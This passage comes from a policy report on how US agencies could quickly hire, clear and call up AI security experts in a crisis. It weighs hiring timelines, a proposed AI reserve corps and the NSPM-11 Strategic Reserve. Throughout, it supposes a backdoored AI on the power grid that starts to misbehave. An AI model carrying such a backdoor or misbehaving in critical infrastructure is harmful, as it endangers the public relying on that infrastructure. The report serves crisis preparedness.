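| Make the appointment | Days to two weeks, if the agency can use its fastest route | Done | Yes |
| Get permission to start work | About 24 days | Done | Yes |
| Get a full Top Secret clearance | About 148 days, plus any SCI review | Done | Yes, but it has to stay valid |
| Issue a badge, accounts and equipment | A few weeks | Done | Yes |
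| Train the engineer | Rushed, during the crisis | A short briefing | Mostly |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Starts from nothing | Has to cover the company involved | Only partly |
| Get the employer to release the engineer | Needs negotiation | Needs confirmation | Only partly |

If the agency ran as many steps as possible at the same time, the first engineer could begin unclassified work after about a month and see Top Secret material after about five months. An interim clearance might allow that access sooner. Without one, the fastest hiring route would be nearly useless for classified work, because its 60-day limit would run out more than two months before the engineer was cleared. If the engineer came as a contractor, the clearance alone could take eight months.

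In an emergency, officials would presumably move the engineer to the front of the queue, so these averages may overstate the delay for one person. They are a better guide to the delay if agencies needed a hundred people at once.

The second engineer might start within a day or two. The main uncertainty is the conflict check, because nobody can know in advance whose system will fail. The agency can prepare by reviewing each expert's finances early and by recruiting from several companies, so it can call someone else if one engineer has a conflict.

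Zero-hour status also has to be maintained. A contractor's clearance generally lasts only while the person stays with the same cleared company and is likely to need access to classified information. After more than 24 months without access, the person needs a new clearance. AI specialists change jobs often, so if an agency cleared a hundred people and didn't keep track of them, much of its list could be out of date two years later. The initial cost is modest, however. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency upwards of $5,000, so a hundred would cost at least about half a million dollars.

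### What the proposals would speed up

O'Brien and colleagues propose using contracts to reduce the time it takes to find and engage experts. Agencies would identify the AI security specialists already working for them under contract and check whether they could move those people to a crisis team. They would also add crisis clauses to new contracts and set up IDIQ contracts and zero-hour retainers in advance. Checking existing contracts is the obvious first step, because it needs no new law and the people already have clearances. It would probably leave gaps, since agencies didn't choose these contractors with AI emergencies in mind.

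Building AI Surge Capacity proposes a fast-track clearance process for AI security experts that agencies could activate in an emergency, with money for more investigators. Agencies would also run their other suitability checks alongside the clearance process, accept each other's clearances, and give people on interim clearances enough access to do the job. More investigators would be of limited help with contractor cases, because the decision stage now takes longer than the investigation. A fast track would also delay other applicants unless it came with more staff.

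Even if the government met its 75-day target for Top Secret clearances, experts would miss the first two months of a crisis. A faster process would still help with longer jobs, such as replacing the grid's AI altogether. For the first week, the only dependable option is to clear experts before a crisis, through contracts, individual appointments or a reserve corps.

The drug proposal would enlarge the pool of experts more than it would speed up hiring. Agencies would consider a shorter period of past drug use, or grant waivers to people with essential skills when the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. The case for this is fairly good, since some of these experts already protect very sensitive systems at their companies. But a federal statute bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses drugs illegally, and allows no waiver. An engineer who still uses marijuana would have to stop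 before applying, even in a state where it is legal.

The proposal to strengthen agencies' hiring staff supports all the others. Agencies would recruit people who understand AI jobs, train their existing hiring managers, and build relationships with companies and research groups, ideally with dedicated money from Congress. A recruiter who already knew which engineers could find a backdoor would save the first engineer's agency most of its week of searching, and could keep the zero-hour list current as people changed jobs.

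None of these measures would resolve a conflict of interest under section 208, make noncitizens eligible for clearances, or require a company to release its staff. The company whose model had failed would be eager to help in order to limit the damage to its reputation, but its engineers would have the most serious conflicts. Other companies would have less to gain from helping, and might want to keep their own experts to check whether their models had the same flaw.

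## How would an AI reserve corps work, and has the government built one?

An AI reserve corps is a pool of outside experts whom the government vets, clears and trains before a crisis, and calls up when one begins. It is the most ambitious of the six proposals, and the only one that O'Brien and colleagues think might be enough on its own. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to start setting up something similar, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve. By early December there was no public sign that it had any members.

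### Starting with the people already in government

O'Brien and colleagues want each agency to start by listing the AI security experts it already employs and sending the list to OPM. The list would cover their clearances, training and any second field they know, such as biology or network defense. Without it, a recruiter for the corps couldn't tell which skills the government lacks. If the National Laboratories already had ten people who could search a model for a backdoor, the corps could look for data forensics specialists instead.

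The list would also help an agency identify the work its regular employees do, which it has to know because outsiders on expert appointments are not allowed to do that work. In a crisis, permanent staff also have to brief the outsiders and judge their findings, and the list would show who could do it.

O'Brien and colleagues think agencies could make these inventories within months and without a new law, which may be optimistic. A 2020 law already required OPM to estimate how many federal employees worked on AI, yet three years later the Defense Department still had trouble identifying its own AI workers. The task is hard partly because agencies need a common vocabulary for AI skills, and the report offers its eight categories as a starting point.

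### How the corps would work

A program office inside one agency would run the corps, perhaps under a "National AI Incident Coordinator". The office would recruit people with particular skills from companies, universities, nonprofits, and federally funded research and development centers, as well as independent researchers. It would start the security clearance process as soon as it decided to take someone on. Reservists would stay in their regular jobs until called up, and those jobs would keep their skills current at no cost to the government.

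If the suspect AI on the power grid started to misbehave, the federal task force would ask the program office for people who can find a backdoor. The office would search its list by skill, set aside anyone who works for the model's developer, and contact the rest. Those who came would already have clearances and would know from earlier exercises who gives the orders. Because one office would handle requests from every agency, the Energy Department and the Pentagon would not compete for the same engineer.

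The rules for a call-up are the least developed part of the plan. O'Brien and colleagues leave them to Congress, and don't say how serious a crisis would have to be to trigger a call-up or whether a reservist could refuse. They suggest Homeland Security's Surge Capacity Force as a model, but that force sends federal employees from other agencies to help after disasters, so it offers little guidance on calling up people who work for private companies.

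Reservists would be Special Government Employees (SGEs). During a call-up they could receive standard federal pay, or more if Congress allowed it. "Building AI Surge Capacity" also urges employers to make up the difference between federal pay and reservists' usual pay as far as the law permits, including by continuing to grant them shares. Employer top-ups would cost the government little, but they would leave reservists financially tied to their companies while working on a crisis in their own industry. To limit conflicts of interest, agencies could set up information barriers that keep a company's engineer away from decisions affecting that company.

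Reservists would also get job protection like that of military reservists, whose employers generally have to take them back after their service. OPM can't impose that duty on private companies by changing its hiring rules, so this protection would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

Former officials warned O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because members come from different institutions, have rarely worked together, and may not know who is in charge. The paper therefore suggests joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which reservists and agencies would work through a simulated crisis and then review what went wrong. The office could hold them alongside major AI conferences that many reservists would already be attending. Easier joint training is probably the corps' best advantage over standby contracts, which can also provide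 cleared experts but make shared practice harder to arrange.

It is less clear why a busy researcher would join. "Building AI Surge Capacity" suggests appealing to researchers' sense of mission and offering them useful contacts and government experience. Their employers might get public recognition, tax incentives or staff with clearances. These are modest rewards for people with very high salaries, though the corps would take little of their time in a normal year, with two three-day exercises.

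### Where to put it

O'Brien and colleagues compare four possible homes for the corps without choosing one.

| Home | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige, and a record of hosting technology teams such as the US Digital Service | Few staff to run operations; vulnerable when a new administration changes priorities |
| Energy Department | Deep scientific expertise, long ties with universities and FFRDCs, and a role in protecting the grid | Emergency response is not its main job |
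| Homeland Security | Legal powers over emergencies, infrastructure and cybersecurity; experience with surge staffing | Busy with other priorities; its reputation may put off recruits |
| NIST | Its AI testing center, CAISI, understands both the crises and the experts | Small budget, heavy workload and little crisis experience |

The Energy Department seems a better home for the corps than Homeland Security, provided that Homeland Security's emergency managers help plan the exercises and call-ups. Homeland Security looks like the natural choice, but it could have trouble recruiting. "Building AI Surge Capacity" reports that a number of researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a program it sponsored, because of its reputation for bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work. The corps would need these researchers most, and they can easily decline.

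### What the president ordered

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a long memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. Section 5(b), a single paragraph, gave the director of OPM 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts to establish" the Strategic Reserve. The table compares the reserve with the proposed corps.

| | Proposed reserve corps | Strategic Reserve in NSPM-11 |
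|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Respond to AI crises | Support work on "AI national security issues, as needed" |
| Members | Experts from companies, universities, FFRDCs and nonprofits, and independent researchers | "Non-governmental AI talent" |
| Leadership | A program office in one of four possible homes | OPM, in coordination with Homeland Security |
| Size | No figure | No figure |
| Clearances | Before a crisis | No rule |
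| Call-up | Through the program office, under rules that Congress would write | No rule beyond "as needed" |
| Status and pay | SGE status; federal pay, with employers making up the difference | No rule |
| Job protection | Similar to that of military reservists | No rule |
| Exercises | Perhaps twice a year | No rule |
| Money | A dedicated appropriation | Subject to available appropriations |
| Legal basis | Preferably an act of Congress | The memorandum |

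Presidential memoranda usually leave details to the agencies, so the gaps are not a fault in themselves, but OPM could fill them in ways that create something quite different from a crisis corps. The order for the reserve appears in a section on building capacity for AI adoption, and the reserve's stated purpose is broad enough to include helping the military choose software. However, the memorandum also defines "AI incident response", a term that appears nowhere else in its public text. The drafters evidently had emergencies in mind, perhaps for the memorandum's planned classified annex.

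OPM is a reasonable choice to start the work because it can create a new hiring category without waiting for Congress. But it has no role in responding to crises, and the memorandum doesn't specify who would run the reserve once it exists. OPM must consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and several White House officials, but not the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. CAISI has more experience than most agencies in judging AI specialists, so OPM should consult it anyway, as it is free to do.

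There is no evidence that the 2025 report led to the order, and others were making similar proposals. In March 2026, for example, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute asked Congress to create a part-time "Tech Force Reserve" and a special hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts.

### What has happened since

OPM had announced no members, rules or budget for the reserve by early December, two months after the deadline. It may still have complied with the order, since a few planning meetings would arguably count as initiating efforts. Some of the planning could also be secret, but a reserve has to recruit people from outside government, which is hard to do in secret, and OPM has publicized its other technology hiring. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the memorandum as "establishing" a reserve of top experts, which overstates what the government has visibly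 done so far.

Congress could give the reserve a firmer legal basis through the annual defense authorization act. In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* listed the main workforce provisions in the House drafts for fiscal 2027, none of which would create a reserve. Two would require staff who buy military technology to understand AI. A third would set up a pilot program to bring recruits from Tech Force, a federal hiring program, into the Pentagon, and a fourth would test faster recruiting in critical technologies, including AI.

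According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number, which suggests it was not yet law. Negotiators could add a reserve to the final text, but until they do, the memorandum appears to be the Strategic Reserve's only basis.

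### Tech Force and War Force

Tech Force is easy to confuse with the Strategic Reserve because OPM leads both. Tech Force brings technology workers, mostly early in their careers, into agencies for two years. War Force is a Tech Force drive to recruit software engineers to work at the Pentagon (OPM, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*). Its recruits are also young and serve for two years (Tucker 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*).

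These programs add to the government's ordinary workforce. Their recruits leave any previous job and work full time whether or not there is a crisis, while reservists would keep their jobs and might never serve. Two-year recruits could still be useful in an emergency, since they would already have accounts, badges and some idea of how their agency works. But few would have recent experience building the most advanced models, and that experience is the main reason for calling on outsiders.

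Tech Force also suggests how quickly OPM might build a reserve. It began in December 2025 with a goal of 1,000 people in its first group. By May 2026, agencies had hired about 200, but only 10 had started work. The number at work reached about 60 in June and about 500 in November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding, and another official said the federal hiring preference for veterans had made things difficult.

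Dividing responsibility between OPM and other agencies could delay the reserve. OPM recruits for Tech Force, but individual agencies have to hire, onboard and pay the recruits. *US Tech Force*, by LawAI, the legal research group that helped write the 2025 report, warned that this division could cause friction. The Strategic Reserve puts OPM in the lead but gives no agency a clear duty to pay. If the reserve moved at Tech Force's early pace from October 2026, its first members would be in place around March 2027. That estimate allows no extra time for Top Secret clearances.

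### Would it last?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the Strategic Reserve lacks both the money and the legal authority to survive a change of administration. This is a serious objection because a new president will take office in January 2029, and *Building AI Surge Capacity* described a crisis as plausible within two to five years of November 2025, or between November 2027 and November 2030. If the reserve lapsed when the new president took office, it could be missing for about 22 of those 36 months.

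The group wants Congress to use the defense act to create a reserve of cleared experts with its own funding. O'Brien and colleagues also prefer legislation, mainly because only Congress can loosen the pay rules, but they accept that the executive branch could start sooner. The two approaches could be combined, with OPM recruiting a small first cohort under existing law and Congress then deciding whether to pay for a larger one. A law wouldn't guarantee the reserve's survival, since Congress could still cut its budget. And a reserve that Congress designed around the Pentagon's needs might be of little use in a biological attack or a failure of the civilian power grid.

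Keeping the members is a separate problem. Homeland Security's AI Corps, for example, has lost some of the people who joined in 2024. They were regular staff, so their departures are partly an argument for a reserve, whose members could keep better-paid jobs. They may also have left for reasons unrelated to pay, such as the administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce.

A reserve can lose people too, and these losses are harder to notice than an employee's resignation because a reservist who has changed jobs or lost interest stays on the list until someone calls. Exercises twice a year would show the office who still turns up.

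### Who would direct the reservists?

Some of the money for a reserve might be better spent on permanent staff. Outsiders can't decide for themselves which system to examine first or whether to shut down part of the grid, and an official who doesn't understand their findings can only accept them on trust. Agencies already need staff who can judge contractors' advice, and the White House budget office tells them to arrange in advance for an official to review contractors' decisions. Most reservists would formally be federal employees, but they would need the same kind of supervision.

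The size of the permanent staff limits the size of a useful reserve. If one experienced federal specialist can direct five reservists, a center with 20 specialists could take on 100, but only if every specialist dropped all other work. CAISI probably has a few dozen people in total, and it would be busy with its own crisis work.

O'Brien and colleagues don't dispute the need for permanent expertise, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a reserve as well as a permanent, higher-paid AI career track in the armed services. The two complement each other in principle, but CAISI has struggled to get even its present budget, and a reserve that drew on the same funds could leave fewer people able to direct it. It is safer to fund a core of permanent specialists first and add reservists as that core grows.

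### Competing for the same people

During an AI crisis, employers may be unwilling to release experts they need to check their own models. This makes call-ups harder for an AI reserve than for most other reserves. After a hurricane in Florida, for example, a reservist's employer in Ohio can usually manage without them for a few weeks.

The Army already has a small part-time unit of technology executives, Detachment 201, which shows that senior people from the industry will sign up. By June 2026 it had seven members, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*). But they advise senior military officials in ordinary times, so their companies haven't had to spare them while facing an emergency of their own. The unit has also drawn complaints about conflicts of interest, because the members' companies hold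 billions of dollars in defense contracts.

Job protection would let reservists leave to serve without fear of being fired, but it wouldn't make their employers happy to lose them. The corps should therefore recruit more people than a crisis would need, from a wide range of employers. If conflicts of interest and reluctant employers ruled out half the list, a task force that needed 20 experts would require a list of at least 40 with the right skills. Professors and nonprofit researchers would be especially valuable because most of their employers have no commercial model to protect, and because companies may object to letting a rival's engineer see how their models work.

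### Do the experts have to join the government?

In some crises the government may not need to appoint anyone. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI brought in outside specialists on its own. The memorandum that ordered the Strategic Reserve also requires the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, which might involve sharing threat intelligence and testing systems together. Through these partnerships, a company's engineers could help without changing employers, and the company could choose whom to send.

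This would often be quicker than a call-up, and officials should probably try it first when a company is cooperative and its model is not under suspicion. But the partnerships cover only "willing" companies, and the engineers would still take orders from the company. When the developer of the grid's AI is a suspect, or the evidence is secret, the government needs experts who have clearances and answer to a federal official.
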